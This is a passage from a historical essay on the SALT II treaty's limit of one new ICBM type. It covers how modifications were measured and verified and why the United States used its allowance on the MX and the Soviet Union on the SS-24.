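With 430-pound reentry vehicles, the missile is four percent heavier than the baseline in both launch-weight and throw-weight and about three percent longer, and it passes every test. With 445-pound reentry vehicles, the 104,000-pound missile weighs only 60 pounds more, but its throw-weight is six percent above the baseline, so it is a new type even though it passes the other five tests.

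The version with two reentry vehicles is the original missile with 800 pounds of reentry vehicles and 6,000 pounds of propellant removed. Its throw-weight is 27 percent lower and its launch-weight nearly 7 percent lower, but the exception covers both reductions. If the country removed the same amount of propellant but kept all four reentry vehicles, the launch-weight would fall by 6 percent and the missile would count as new.

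Removing three of the four reentry vehicles would satisfy the exception but break the rule that a single reentry vehicle must make up at least half of the missile's throw-weight. The remaining 400-pound reentry vehicle would make up only 22 percent of an 1,800-pound throw-weight. With the same bus and penetration aids, a single reentry vehicle would have to weigh at least 1,400 pounds to comply.

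### What a country could still change

Accuracy was the most important feature that the definition left out. By a standard approximation, a warhead's ability to destroy a silo rises with its yield to the power of two-thirds and falls with the square of the miss distance. Halving the miss distance therefore helps as much as increasing the yield eightfold. A country could halve the miss distance with a better guidance system and still call the missile the same type, which the abandoned American definition of 1977 would not have allowed.

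The treaty did not limit yield either, so a more powerful warhead could go into a reentry vehicle of the same weight. Moving a missile from a silo to a truck or a train did not make it new, although the temporary protocol restricted mobile launchers separately.

The treaty also did not limit design work on new types. Paragraph 7 prohibits developing, testing or deploying an ICBM heavier than the SS-18, but paragraph 9 prohibits only flight-testing and deploying a new type. A country could therefore design and build a second new missile and fire its engines on the ground, as long as the missile never flew. In Article I, the parties promise "to exercise restraint in the development of new types," but the treaty attaches no specific limit to that promise.

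One likely reason for these omissions is that the other side could not have checked compliance. Podvig's archival figures suggest that American intelligence underestimated the miss distance of the newest Soviet missiles by at least a fifth, so a five percent limit on accuracy would have been unenforceable. Both governments also wanted to protect their own programs. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Capabilities of the United States to Monitor the SALT II Treaty* (1979) found that negotiators left some provisions imprecise partly to protect those programs, but it did not name the provisions.

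### Could the other side measure a five percent change?

The number of stages and the type of propellant were the easiest features to check because neither required a precise measurement. A missile's acceleration changes abruptly when a stage burns out and drops away, and solid and liquid engines behave differently in flight. Telemetry and sensors tracking the ascent could reveal both features.

Satellite photographs were the main evidence of a missile's length and diameter. For the hypothetical missile above, five percent is three feet of length but only four inches of diameter, so a photograph clear enough to check the length might not be clear enough to check the diameter. If the missile traveled in a sealed canister, the photograph would show only the canister. The treaty banned shelters over silos if they impeded verification, but it did not require either side to display its missiles.

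Weight was harder to determine. An accelerometer on the missile measures thrust divided by mass, so analysts who intercept its readings and can estimate the thrust can calculate the mass. If their estimate of thrust is off by three percent, so is their estimate of mass. To find the throw-weight, they also have to subtract the empty weight of the last stage. Suppose this stage weighs 1,000 pounds and carries a throw-weight of 3,000 pounds. A three percent error in the combined 4,000 pounds is 120 pounds, or four percent of the throw-weight. This error is just within the five percent limit, but it is twice the difference between the legal and illegal missiles in the table.

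Analysts had some independent evidence. An American radar in the Aleutian Islands tracked descending Soviet reentry vehicles, which helped analysts calculate throw-weight. They could also use telemetry to detect weight that photographs would not show. According to the Heritage Foundation, American analysts decoded signals from the shorter-range SS-20 and concluded that it had flown with about 2,000 pounds of ballast. Detecting that much ballast does not show that they could have detected a change of 100 or 200 pounds.

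Some critics thought the five percent rule was too fine for American intelligence to enforce. *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification* cites a reported uncertainty of about ten percent in American estimates of the volume of existing Soviet ICBMs. It also points out that the SS-19 first flew in early 1973, but American intelligence was not confident enough about its size and throw-weight to question Moscow until early 1975. The SS-19 had about 45 percent more volume than the SS-11, and even that large a difference took two years to establish.

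The ten percent error in volume is a weaker objection than it appears, because the treaty did not limit volume and errors of just over three percent in both length and diameter are enough to produce it. If analysts consistently measured a missile as slightly too large, much of the error would also cancel out when they compared an old version with a new one. The objection is stronger for launch-weight, because if analysts estimated propellant from the missile's volume, the error in volume would also affect their weight estimate.

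The two-year delay is harder to dismiss. It happened before the Soviet Union began encrypting telemetry on a large scale and before the United States lost its listening posts in Iran. The American posts in Turkey were older and farther away, and missed some of the data.

Malcolm Toon, the American ambassador in Moscow, was also worried about the loss of the Iranian posts. At a hearing in July 1979, published in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The SALT II Treaty* (1979), he said he had withheld judgment on whether the treaty was verifiable until experts briefed him in Washington. They convinced him that the United States would detect any "militarily significant" violation, by which he meant one that could affect the strategic balance. This standard was much looser than the five percent rule, which sixty extra pounds on a missile could break without affecting the balance.

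The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reached a more qualified judgment that October. It had high or fairly high confidence that the United States could monitor most numerical limits. It considered limits on weapon characteristics "far more difficult" to monitor, but expected that the United States could monitor most of them with moderate to high confidence. It had low confidence for some provisions, which its public findings do not identify. It also warned that a combination of changes in Soviet practice, even ones the treaty permitted, could make weapon characteristics much harder to monitor.

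Senator John Glenn considered attaching conditions to the Senate's approval. According to *SALT Verification Fears Begin to Ease in Senate*, one would have required both countries to announce every missile test in advance. The treaty exempted single test-range launches that stayed within a country's own territory from advance notice. Glenn also wanted a voluntary agreement to stop encrypting telemetry. If Moscow refused, the United States might encrypt whatever telemetry the Soviet Union did. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Capability of the United States to Monitor Compliance With the Start Treaty* notes that the later START treaty required both sides to exchange unencrypted telemetry from all ICBM and SLBM flight tests.

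Under SALT II, a government that suspected a six percent change could raise it in the Standing Consultative Commission. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner, said in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) that the commission's proceedings stayed private unless both commissioners agreed to release them, which he thought had made the exchanges more candid. The accused side could volunteer measurements of its missile but did not have to, and the accuser would have to decide how much to reveal about its own ability to measure. By 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Reagan was accusing the Soviet Union of deploying a second new type, the SS-25, and of encrypting telemetry from its missile tests.

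## Why did the United States use its allowance on the MX?

The United States used its allowance on the MX because the Air Force had wanted a large new ICBM since 1971 and had no other new ICBM far enough along in development to be an alternative. The treaty limited the MX to ten reentry vehicles, although the missile could have carried twelve, and probably set its maximum weight. The treaty had much less effect on how many missiles the Air Force eventually received, which depended mainly on a long argument over where to put them.

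### What the Air Force asked for

In November 1971 Strategic Air Command, the Air Force command that operated American bombers and ICBMs, set out its requirements for a new missile. *MX Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Program* (Medalia, 1977), a Congressional Research Service brief updated until 1981, lists the main ones. The missile had to have a large throw-weight, to narrow the Soviet lead, and more reentry vehicles than the three on Minuteman III. It had to be accurate enough to destroy hardened targets such as silos. It also had to survive a Soviet attack, so it had to be mobile and protected against shock and electromagnetic pulse.

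These requirements conflicted. A heavy missile with many accurate reentry vehicles is a good weapon against silos, but it is hard to move, and an enemy can justify using several warheads to destroy it. The Air Force settled on a heavy missile early and spent the next decade looking for a way to protect it.

The large missile came out of studies made between 1974 and 1976, according to a briefing chart in the Department of Defense's *ICBM and Strategic Force Modernization Options* (1979). It was the favored design by the time of the Pentagon's first formal review of the program in March 1976. Vance and Gromyko did not discuss exempting one new ICBM with MIRVs until 1978, so the allowance cannot be the original reason for the missile's size.

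### The missiles that Carter could have chosen

By the spring of 1979 the Pentagon wanted a decision on full-scale development, the last stage of engineering before production. Its options paper compared several ways to modernize American nuclear forces. *The MX Missile and Multiple Protective Structure Basing* (Soule and Davison, 1979), a Congressional Budget Office study, looked more closely at which missile to build. Together, the studies covered six candidates.

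| Candidate | Size | Reentry vehicles | What limited its size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size MX | 92 inches across, about 192,000 pounds | 10 | the treaty, by the Pentagon's figures |
| Partly common MX | 83 inches across | 10 | two stages shared with the Navy's Trident II |
| Air-launched MX | 150,000 pounds | 10 | the aircraft |
| Trident II on land | 83 inches across, 44 feet long | 6 | the tubes of the Trident submarine |
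| Road-mobile MX | 90,000 pounds | 5 | public roads |
| Modified Minuteman III | 78,000 pounds | 3 | the existing missile |

The MX's strongest rival was the Navy's planned Trident II. The Navy estimated that one missile for both services would cost at least $6.9 billion to develop, compared with $9.9 billion for two separate ones. A shared missile also reduced the risk of wasting money, because the Navy could still use it if Congress refused to pay for a new way of basing ICBMs.

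But a land-based Trident II would have arrived a year later than the MX, with a throw-weight of about 5,000 pounds compared with the MX's 7,850. A single design fault could also have disabled missiles both on land and at sea. This was a real concern because the Navy had found a reliability problem in its Poseidon missile only a few years earlier.

Under a compromise, the Air Force and Navy would have shared two of the three main stages and built the rest separately, saving only about $350 million. The narrower missile could carry ten of the new Mk 12A reentry vehicles, while press reports at the time said the 92-inch version could carry eleven. SALT II would allow only ten, so the narrower missile could carry as many as the United States could legally have used. The wider missile did have spare payload capacity for decoys or bigger warheads.

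Modifying Minuteman III was the cheapest choice for a small force. Development would have cost about $600 million, compared with nearly $5 billion for a new missile. Some people also preferred it because it was less accurate. They argued that an American missile able to destroy Soviet silos would give Moscow a reason to fire first in a crisis. Modifying Minuteman would probably also have left the one-new-type allowance unused.

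The mobile versions had more obvious problems. The road-mobile missiles would have stayed on military bases in peacetime and driven away on warning of war. The Pentagon expected none of them to survive a surprise attack, about 10 percent to survive with an hour and a half's warning, and 85 percent with five hours'. Aircraft could have carried a bigger missile and taken off more quickly, but could have stayed in the air for only about nine hours, and the Pentagon rated the aircraft plan the least cost-effective.

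The United States could also have built no new ICBM and relied more on submarines and cruise missiles. The Department of Defense estimated that this would save about $25 billion through 1990 compared with the main alternatives, but objected that the United States would appear to be giving up survivable ICBMs because of Soviet strength.

### Why a big missile looked cheaper

The choice of missile depended heavily on how many warheads the United States wanted to survive a Soviet attack. For three of the candidates, Soule and Davison calculated the cost of hiding a few missiles in a large field of mostly empty shelters.

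| Surviving warheads | MX | Trident II on land | Modified Minuteman III |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $30.9 billion | $26.7 billion | $19.6 billion |
| 1,000 | $34.7 billion | $31.0 billion | $30.9 billion |
| 1,500 | $37.8 billion | $35.0 billion | $109.0 billion |
| 2,000 | $40.7 billion | $41.5 billion | not feasible |

The Minuteman figures rise so steeply because the United States had only 550 of the missiles, carrying 1,650 warheads. For 1,000 warheads to survive, 61 percent of the shelters would have to survive, which would take about 10,300 shelters. For 1,500 warheads, 91 percent would have to survive, which would take 41,800 shelters. With ten warheads on each MX, the United States could lose a much larger share of its missiles and still have the same number of warheads left.

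SALT II's limit on launchers contributed to the choice of the MX. The treaty would allow a combined total of 1,320 missile launchers with MIRVs and bombers with long-range cruise missiles. If the United States kept about 600 such launchers on submarines and 173 such bombers, it would have room for about 550 ICBMs with MIRVs, the same number it already had. It could then add warheads to its MIRVed ICBM force only by putting more on each missile. A force of 550 Minuteman IIIs could carry 1,650 warheads, while 550 MXs could carry 5,500.

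### Carter's decision

The National Security Council met on 4 and 5 June 1979, according to the source notes in the State Department's *National Security Policy*. On 7 June, eleven days before he signed SALT II, Carter chose the 192,000-pound missile, the largest design anyone had proposed. A White House spokesman described it as "permitted under SALT II" and "as capable as any missile the Soviets can deploy" (Granum, 1979, *Remarks by the Deputy Press Secretary on the President's Decision on Deployment*).

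The second claim was generous, since the MX had only about half the throw-weight of the SS-18, though it would carry as many reentry vehicles and deliver them more accurately. But the claim shows what the administration wanted people to conclude. The Pentagon's options paper rated the MX in shelters highest for its "perceptual value," the impression of strength it would give, but rated the Trident II plan at least as cost-effective. Carter was about to ask the Senate to approve a treaty that let the Soviet Union keep its heavy missiles, and a smaller American missile would have been harder to defend there. That was probably part of the reason for his choice, although the published notes do not include what he and his advisers said.

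### How far did the treaty shape the missile?

SALT II most clearly affected the number of reentry vehicles the MX would carry. *MX Missile*, an appendix to a 1981 study of MX basing by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, found that the bus could carry twelve Mk 12As, or eleven of a heavier type then in development, but that SALT II would limit it to ten. Lieutenant General Kelly Burke, who ran Air Force research and development, explained that the Air Force was designing for the higher numbers in case the limit of ten was "not obtained," so the treaty did not make it build a smaller bus.

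The treaty also seems to have capped the missile's weight. It made the SS-19 the ceiling for light ICBMs but gave no figures for it. A Department of Defense paper put the limit at "about 192 klb and ten RV's," or 192,000 pounds and ten reentry vehicles. The MX weighed about 192,000 pounds, which suggests that its designers used all the weight they thought the treaty allowed, although the Pentagon may simply have been using its planned missile as shorthand for the limit. The same paper listed being smaller than SALT II permitted as a drawback of both the road-mobile missile and the land-based Trident II.

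The throw-weight figures are more confusing. Medalia gives 7,900 pounds for the MX and 7,525 for the SS-19, and Friel's earlier figure for what was probably the SS-19 was only 7,000. By these numbers, the MX would have been 5 to 13 percent over the ceiling, and the treaty would have banned it as a heavy ICBM.

The most likely explanation is that the published estimates of the SS-19's throw-weight were too low. When the two governments exchanged measurements for the START treaty in the early 1990s, the Soviet Union declared a throw-weight of 4,350 kilograms (about 9,600 pounds) for the SS-19, and the United States declared 3,950 kilograms (about 8,700 pounds) for the MX. Measured in the same way, the MX's throw-weight was about nine percent lower. The Air Force may have built to a ceiling lower than the real one because it had to estimate the weight of a missile it had never seen up close.

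Nuclear Weapon Archive's *The Peacekeeper (MX) ICBM* (1997) claims that SALT II's weight limits forced the Air Force to remove some of the missile's propellant, which shortened its range. That would make sense if the working limit was 192,000 pounds, since the finished missile weighed about 195,000. But the account cites no source, and Reagan had ended the American commitment to SALT II before the first missiles entered service.

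The treaty set no maximum length or diameter for a light ICBM, so the choice between a 92-inch and an 83-inch diameter depended on cost, range, payload and cooperation with the Navy. The treaty also did not require the smaller candidates to be as small as they were. A 90,000-pound missile was the largest that fit within a 200,000-pound limit on the combined weight of the missile and its truck. The full-size MX could approach the treaty's weight limit only because the Air Force planned to move it on specially built roads.

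### Did a single allowance favor a large missile?

In principle, the limit of one new missile gave a country a reason to make that missile as capable as it could, because it couldn't correct the choice later. If the United States had used its allowance on the 90,000-pound road-mobile missile, it could have enlarged it to no more than 94,500 pounds while the treaty lasted. With two allowances, it could have built a large missile for silos or shelters and a small one for trucks.

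This probably strengthened the case for the MX in 1979, when officials were counting unused weight as a disadvantage. It did not create that case, since the Air Force had preferred a large missile before the allowance existed. The ceilings on launchers are more likely to have been an early influence. Ford and Brezhnev agreed on the limit of 1,320 at Vladivostok in 1974, and after that, American planners had to assume a fixed number of launchers and could add warheads only by putting more on each missile.

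In 1983 a presidential commission led by Brent Scowcroft, a retired general who had been Ford's national security adviser, similarly argued that limits on launchers had encouraged both countries to build large missiles with many warheads. It recommended counting warheads instead.

### Hiding 200 missiles

The United States still had to decide where to base the MX. Congress had declared in 1976 that the missile's basing must be survivable (Medalia, 1981, *Assessing the Options for Preserving ICBM Survivability*). Ordinary silos no longer seemed survivable, so the Air Force looked first at underground trenches and then, in 1978, at thousands of vertical shelters. On 7 September 1979, Carter announced a plan to base 200 missiles in a system of multiple shelters (Office of the Historian). The plan called for about 4,600 shelters, or 23 for each missile.

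Soule and Davison give an example of how this could protect the missiles. Suppose the United States hid 310 missiles among 5,500 shelters and the Soviet Union aimed 4,440 warheads at them, one per shelter. If 85 percent of the Soviet missiles worked and 98 percent of the warheads they delivered destroyed their targets, about 3,700 shelters would be lost. A third of the shelters would survive, along with about 100 missiles and 1,000 warheads.

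The plan would work only if the Soviet Union could not greatly increase its number of warheads. SALT II helped by limiting both the number of launchers with MIRVs and the number of reentry vehicles on each missile. Soule and Davison estimated that without the limit on reentry vehicles, the Soviet Union could put some 15,000 smaller warheads on its 820 permitted ICBMs with MIRVs. Keeping 1,000 American warheads safe would then cost $48 billion instead of $35 billion. But the treaty was to expire at the end of 1985, several years before the Air Force expected to finish the shelters.

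SALT II also complicated the shelter plan. If each shelter had counted as a launcher, the plan would have broken both the ban on additional fixed ICBM launchers and the ceiling of 820. The United States argued that the canister holding the missile was the launcher and that an empty shelter was not. Even so, the Soviet Union had to be able to count the missiles without learning where they were.

Vertical shelters were the cheapest version, at about $30 billion, but officials worried that Soviet satellites could not count the missiles inside them. Horizontal shelters would have cost about $32 billion, and a network of trenches with removable roofs about $36 billion. *Arms control and the MX*, a University of Southern California dissertation, argues in its abstract that arms control agreements let ICBMs become more capable but made them harder to protect. The shelters support that argument,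 although the treaty also made the shelters more practical by limiting Soviet warheads.

### From 200 missiles to 50

The shelters would have occupied large areas of Nevada and Utah, and many people there opposed them. Reagan criticized the plan in his 1980 campaign, apparently because of its cost, complexity and effects on the region. His administration considered putting the missiles on ships, on aircraft, in very deep silos or in fewer shelters. It could not find an option that satisfied all of the Air Force, Congress and the western states, and it postponed the decision several times.

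On 2 October 1981 Reagan rejected the shelters. He proposed putting the first missiles in existing silos with extra protection and choosing a permanent home by 1984. Critics pointed out that this gave up the main purpose of the program. Every silo would hold a missile, leaving none empty to absorb an attack, and more accurate Soviet missiles could offset the extra protection.

Congress treated the missile and its basing as separate issues. In November the House voted 264 to 139 against deleting research money for the missile and its basing. Two weeks later the Senate voted 90 to 4 to restrict spending on the hardened silos and to require a permanent decision by July 1983.

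In November 1982 the administration next proposed "Dense Pack," which would have put the missiles in very strong silos only 1,800 feet apart. The explosions of the first arriving warheads were supposed to disable the ones behind them, so some American missiles would survive long enough to launch. Skeptics doubted the calculation and thought the Soviet Union could adapt its warheads to defeat the plan. New silos would also have reopened the question of the treaty's ban on additional fixed launchers. In December Congress withheld money for producing the MX.

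Reagan then appointed the Scowcroft Commission. In April 1983 it recommended putting 100 MX missiles in existing Minuteman silos and also developing a much smaller missile. Congress accepted the bargain and released the money. The MX made its first flight in June 1983, five months later than planned.

Two years later Congress limited the number in silos to 50 and required a better basing plan before any more could be deployed. The administration responded with a plan to put another 50 on trains that would leave their bases in a crisis, but President George H. W. Bush canceled it in 1991. Each MX replaced a Minuteman III, so the 50 missiles added 350 warheads to the force. Under Carter's plan, 200 missiles would have added 1,400.

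The first ten missiles became operational in December 1986. The Pentagon's 1979 schedule had called for the first deployment in fiscal year 1986, which ended that September, so the argument over basing delayed the first missiles by only a few months. It had a far greater effect on how many were deployed and how well they could survive an attack. Earlier arguments may have caused a longer delay, because three years passed between the 1976 review and Carter's approval of full-scale development.

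The contractor also delivered guidance units so slowly that at one point up to a third of the missiles in silos had none. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, all 50 missiles were complete by December 1988, and the program had cost about $20 billion, or $400 million for each deployed missile.

The finished missile carried ten reentry vehicles of the heavier and more accurate type that the Pentagon had chosen in January 1982. The bus could hold eleven, but the Air Force kept to ten after the United States abandoned SALT II. With ten, the missile already fell short of the range the Air Force had wanted and could not reach the southernmost Soviet missile fields. An eleventh would have shortened its range further.

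### Improving Minuteman III

The Air Force could get a better ICBM before the MX was ready by upgrading Minuteman III. It gave the missile a more accurate guidance system and began replacing the reentry vehicles on 300 of the 550 missiles with the Mk 12A, which raised the yield of each warhead from about 170 kilotons to 335. By the standard approximation, the higher yield alone improved a warhead's ability to destroy a silo by about 57 percent.

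Neither change made Minuteman III a new type, because the missile kept its three solid-fuel stages and its dimensions. Under the strict definition Washington had favored in 1977, either change could have made it a new type, and the United States would have had to choose between upgrading it and building the MX.

Only the weight of the Mk 12A could have raised a question, because it was somewhat heavier than the reentry vehicle it replaced. Builder and his co-authors gave the missile's throw-weight as 2,150 pounds. Five percent of that is about 107 pounds, so each of the three reentry vehicles could have gained 35 pounds without breaking the rule. The upgraded missile entered service in 1979. If it had flown with the Mk 12A before the treaty's cutoff on 1 May that year, as seems likely, the baseline also included the heavier load.

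The upgrade improved the Minuteman substantially but did not make it a substitute for the MX. Medalia gave a single upgraded Minuteman warhead a 54 percent chance of destroying a target hardened to 2,000 pounds per square inch. Soule and Davison gave each delivered MX warhead a 90 percent chance against the same kind of target, if the missile was as accurate as the Air Force expected.

### Midgetman, the second new missile

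The Scowcroft Commission recommended a small missile that would carry one warhead and weigh about 30,000 pounds. The press called it Midgetman. In 1981, Medalia had already listed small ICBMs as a possible solution to the basing problem, but the commission turned the idea into a national program.

The commission reasoned that a missile with one warhead was a poor target for a first strike and was small enough to carry on a truck. This reasoning was nearly the opposite of the case for the MX.

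Midgetman could not have counted as a modified version of any missile the United States had tested. It weighed less than half as much as a Minuteman, and the exception for missiles carrying fewer reentry vehicles did not cover a smaller airframe. It would therefore have been a second new type, and because the MX had already used the only allowance, the United States could not have flown Midgetman under SALT II.

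Officials could pursue both the MX and Midgetman because the treaty allowed design work and was due to expire before Midgetman could fly. The commission expected full-scale development of Midgetman to begin in 1987 and deployment in the early 1990s.

In June 1985 Reagan also began to connect Midgetman with the SS-25, the Soviet missile that his administration considered an illegal second new type. He argued that the Soviet Union could not undo that violation, reserved the right to respond proportionately, and mentioned Midgetman as especially relevant. This would have given him an argument for testing Midgetman even if the two countries had extended SALT II. He never needed that argument because he ended the American commitment to the treaty in 1986, when Midgetman was still years from flying.

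Midgetman's strongest supporters in Congress were Democrats who had voted for the MX on condition that the smaller missile followed. The Air Force was less enthusiastic. Every warhead needed its own missile, armored truck and crew, so a force of 500 would have been very expensive. The design also grew to about 37,000 pounds. On the first test flight, in May 1989, the missile went off course and controllers destroyed it. A second flight, in April 1991, succeeded. Bush canceled the program in January 1992, a month after the Soviet Union dissolved, and the Air Force never deployed a Midgetman.

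## Why did the Soviet Union use its allowance on the SS-24?

In the spring of 1978 Gromyko insisted that each side's one new ICBM carry a single warhead, but the SS-24, which Moscow later declared as its new type, carried ten. This contradiction arose mostly because the SS-24 was still a single-warhead design in 1978. The Soviet government ordered the change to multiple warheads only on 1 June 1979, seventeen days before Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II.

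The reasons for the change are less clear. The treaty gave Moscow a motive, because a ten-warhead solid-propellant missile could only count as a new type, while a small single-warhead one might pass as a modification of the SS-13. But the SS-24's designers had also been comparing it with the MX since 1977. The treaty probably influenced which missile Moscow called new, but probably did not determine whether the Soviet Union built the SS-24.

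### From one warhead to ten

Yuzhnoye, a design bureau in Dnepropetrovsk, Ukraine, designed the SS-24, as it had the SS-17 and SS-18. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *RT-23 / SS-24 SCALPEL*, the Soviet Union began looking in January 1969 for a solid-propellant ICBM that it could base in several ways. In June 1976 the government ordered Yuzhnoye to develop a light, single-warhead version for silos. Much of what is known about the later work comes from Missilery.info's *15P960 Missile Complex 15G60 (RT-23 UTTH)*, a Russian history that draws on the bureau's own account.

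In the early studies, the missile came out much heavier than planned, and the engineers could not control it reliably during stage separation. They had meant to steer it by injecting hot gas into the engine nozzles, but this was too weak and made the missile bigger. They eventually mounted the nose section on a joint so that it could tilt in flight. Tilting the nose moves the missile's center of mass off the line of thrust, which turns the missile. In the thicker air at low altitude, the nose also works as a rudder.

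A council of chief designers approved the new design on 1 June 1977. It judged that the missile would lift about as much as the MX but would be less accurate, less ready to fire and more vulnerable to nearby nuclear explosions. The council blamed heavy engines, weaker propellant and a first-stage engine that Yuzhnoye had to share with a new submarine missile. It told Yuzhnoye to propose ways of catching up with the MX.

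In 1977 the Soviet Union was planning the SS-24 with roughly the payload of the MX but only one warhead, which Podvig puts at 3.4 megatons. Carter warned Gromyko that September that a country could test a new rocket with one warhead and fit it with MIRVs later, and the SS-24 was large enough to carry them.

The decree of 1 June 1979 replaced the single warhead with eight to ten smaller ones to make the missile more effective, and moved the first flight to early 1982. It also ordered work on an improved version, the RT-23UTTKh. Yuzhnoye would develop it for silos and trains, and the Moscow Institute of Thermal Technology, a rival bureau that specialized in mobile missiles, would develop a version for trucks. Design studies in 1979 and 1980 concluded that, with Soviet technology, the original missile could not carry ten warheads of the specified yield over the required range.

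Carter approved full-scale development of the MX six days after the decree, so the decree could not have been a response to his decision. The Soviet government had, however, known about the MX program for years.

### Which missile was Gromyko protecting?

Gromyko did not name the single-warhead missile he wanted to exempt. It could have been the SS-24 or the missile later known as the SS-25, which the Moscow Institute had begun to develop in 1977. The allowance for one new type could not cover both.

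This problem ended in 1979, when the SS-24 gained its multiple warheads and officials redefined the institute's missile as a modernization of the SS-13, according to a former institute employee writing in Military Review's *Everything was not easy with "Topols"*. He calls this a clarification of the program's direction and does not say what prompted it. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, says the institute's missile got its name partly because the SS-24 had taken the only allowance. The site gives no direct evidence, but its explanation fits the timing.

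This explanation also fits the treaty's definitions. The SS-13 was a three-stage, solid-propellant missile with one warhead, so a new missile of similar size had some chance of qualifying as a modification of it. The Soviet Union had no solid-propellant ICBM with MIRVs, and a missile that switched from liquid to solid propellant counted as new whatever its size. If Moscow wanted both that missile and the SS-24, it needed the allowance for the SS-24.

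### Who made the choice?

Several bodies shared control of the program. The Communist Party's Central Committee and the government issued the decrees that started missile programs and set their deadlines. The Military-Industrial Commission coordinated the ministries and factories. The Defense Ministry, as the customer, wrote the technical requirements, and the chief designers judged whether they could meet them. The Defense Council, a small group of senior political and military leaders, could cancel a program.

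The design bureaus competed for work, and O'Connor writes that the designer most in favor with the government often got the best deal. Podvig writes that the government chose the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 in the early 1970s largely to satisfy their designers and to save money on silos. The government may have accommodated designers in a similar way with the solid-propellant missiles. In March 1979 the Military-Industrial Commission put the heads of Yuzhnoye, the Moscow Institute and the main submarine-missile bureau jointly in charge of coordinating solid-propellant work. Declaring one missile new and the other modified allowed Yuzhnoye and the institute to each keep a program.

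After the treaty, the Soviet government had still not settled on the SS-24 as its next large missile in the "light" class. Podvig found that the Soviet plan of 1980 included a successor to the SS-19, but Moscow later abandoned that successor in favor of the improved SS-24. The limit of one new type would have been a good reason to drop one of them, but so would cost, and the limit might not have forced a choice if the successor could have qualified as a modified SS-19.

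Podvig thinks that inertia inside the Soviet military industry drove the missile programs more than arms control did. He points out that planners had aimed for 6,200 to 6,500 ICBM warheads since the early 1970s and kept that total even as they changed the missiles that would carry them. The history of the SS-24 partly supports him. According to Missilery.info, officials kept adding requirements because the missile mattered so much to the leadership, so the designers had to redo finished work and missed deadlines. The change from one warhead to ten could have been another of these requirements.

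The MX explains the content of those requirements better than the treaty does. Yuzhnoye was trying to match the MX two years before the treaty existed, and it later gave the SS-24 a reentry vehicle similar to the MX's. The SS-24's ten warheads are weak evidence for either explanation, since ten was both the treaty's maximum and the number planned for the MX.

The two missiles took on their treaty-compatible forms in the same year. This is the strongest evidence that the treaty mattered, but it is circumstantial. Podvig gives the date of the change to multiple warheads but not the reason for it, and Yuzhnoye's account does not connect the change with SALT II. Neither describes a meeting where Soviet leaders discussed which missile should get the allowance.

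### Testing, declaration and deployment

Yuzhnoye flew four versions of the SS-24. The table combines dates from Missilery.info, Podvig and the Federation of American Scientists.

| Version | Warheads | First flight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, for silos | 8–10 planned | October 1982 | stopped in February 1983 |
| Original, for trains | 8 or 10 | April 1984 | one train with three missiles, in trial service |
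| Improved, for trains | 10 | February 1985 | in service from late 1987 or 1988 |
| Improved, for silos | 10 | July 1986 | in service from August 1988 |

Missilery.info describes the first launch, from the Plesetsk test site on 26 October 1982, as "partially successful", while the Federation of American Scientists lists it as a failure. The second launch, two months later, succeeded. Four of the eight launches of the original silo version failed, and the Defense Council stopped work on it because the improved version was already under way. Yuzhnoye continued work on the rail version. The truck version was canceled in 1984 after its developers concluded that it would not perform well enough.

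The Soviet Union had to designate a new missile with MIRVs in the Standing Consultative Commission when the missile first flew, which suggests that it declared the SS-24 in late 1982. The exact date is unclear, but the declaration had been made by March 1985. Timbie (1985), a State Department official, told the deputy secretary of state in *The SS–X–24 and SS–X–25* that the Soviets had "declared the SS–X–24 to be their one permitted new-type ICBM." (The X marked a missile not yet in service.) He expected the missile to enter silos in 1986 and trains in 1987.

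The trains came first, and one went on duty in October 1987, probably with missiles of the original type. Each train had three launch cars, a command car, cars for the crew and several diesel locomotives. To fire, the crew opened the roof of a launch car and raised the missile's canister upright, and a gas generator pushed the missile out. A train could do this anywhere on its route, so an attacker had no known silo to aim at. The SALT II protocol had barred mobile ICBM launchers only until the end of 1981, well before the train version flew.

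The first silo-based SS-24s went on duty in August 1988 at Pervomaysk in Ukraine. By the end of 1989 there were 46 in Ukraine and 10 at Tatishchevo in Russia. According to Missilery.info, they replaced SS-19s, although Timbie had expected them to replace SS-17s. If Missilery.info is right, the 56 missiles added 224 warheads, because each SS-24 carried ten and each SS-19 had carried six. In 1990 Soviet leaders halted further silo deployment under a new defense doctrine, even though the factory had at least eight more missiles ready.

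The number of missiles on trains is less certain. Missilery.info's *15P961 Battle Railway Missile System 15Zh61 (RT-23 UTTH)* reports that the Soviet Union built twelve trains between 1987 and 1991. Twelve trains would have carried 36 missiles, but Podvig's archival table lists 33 in 1990. With either number, the full SS-24 force was about 90 missiles with about 900 warheads.

The Soviet force of ICBMs with MIRVs shrank as the SS-24 was deployed. By Podvig's figures, the Soviet Union had 818 launchers for the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 in 1984, two below the treaty's ceiling of 820. It then retired older missiles faster than it added SS-24s, so the total for all four types fell to 744 by 1990.

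### Was the improved version still the same missile?

The improved version could share the allowance only if it kept the original's stages and propellant types and stayed within five percent of the missile's baseline measurements. Deployment began in October 1987, so that baseline was in place by then, and probably earlier.

The published measurements suggest that the improved SS-24 complied. The Federation of American Scientists lists all four versions at 104.5 tonnes, with a diameter of 2.4 meters and a payload of 4.05 tonnes. The exact match suggests that someone copied one version's figures to the others, so it is weak evidence. Missilery.info gives two launch weights for the improved silo version, 104.3 and 104.8 tonnes. Both are well within the permitted margin of about 5.2 tonnes above or below 104.5.

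Yuzhnoye had a practical reason to keep the missile's size. In September 1982 the chief designers estimated that the missile needed about 30 percent more power to meet all the requirements. A full redesign would have meant repeating most of the engine and missile tests, so they kept the layout and chose lighter structures and more energetic propellants for the upper stages. The improved silo version later received a first-stage engine with about 30 percent more thrust than the train version's. SALT II did not limit thrust or the energy of solid propellants.

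The designers also used the bus to help accelerate the missile, which increased the payload by as much as 15 percent. The bus burned liquid propellant and worked rather like a fourth stage, but the treaty counted it toward throw-weight rather than as a stage.

Podvig lists eight warheads for the original train version of the SS-24, so a ten-warhead version was legal only if the missile had flown with ten before its baseline was set. It probably had, because Timbie was already crediting the missile with ten warheads in March 1985, a month after the improved train version first flew.

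### How did it compare with the MX?

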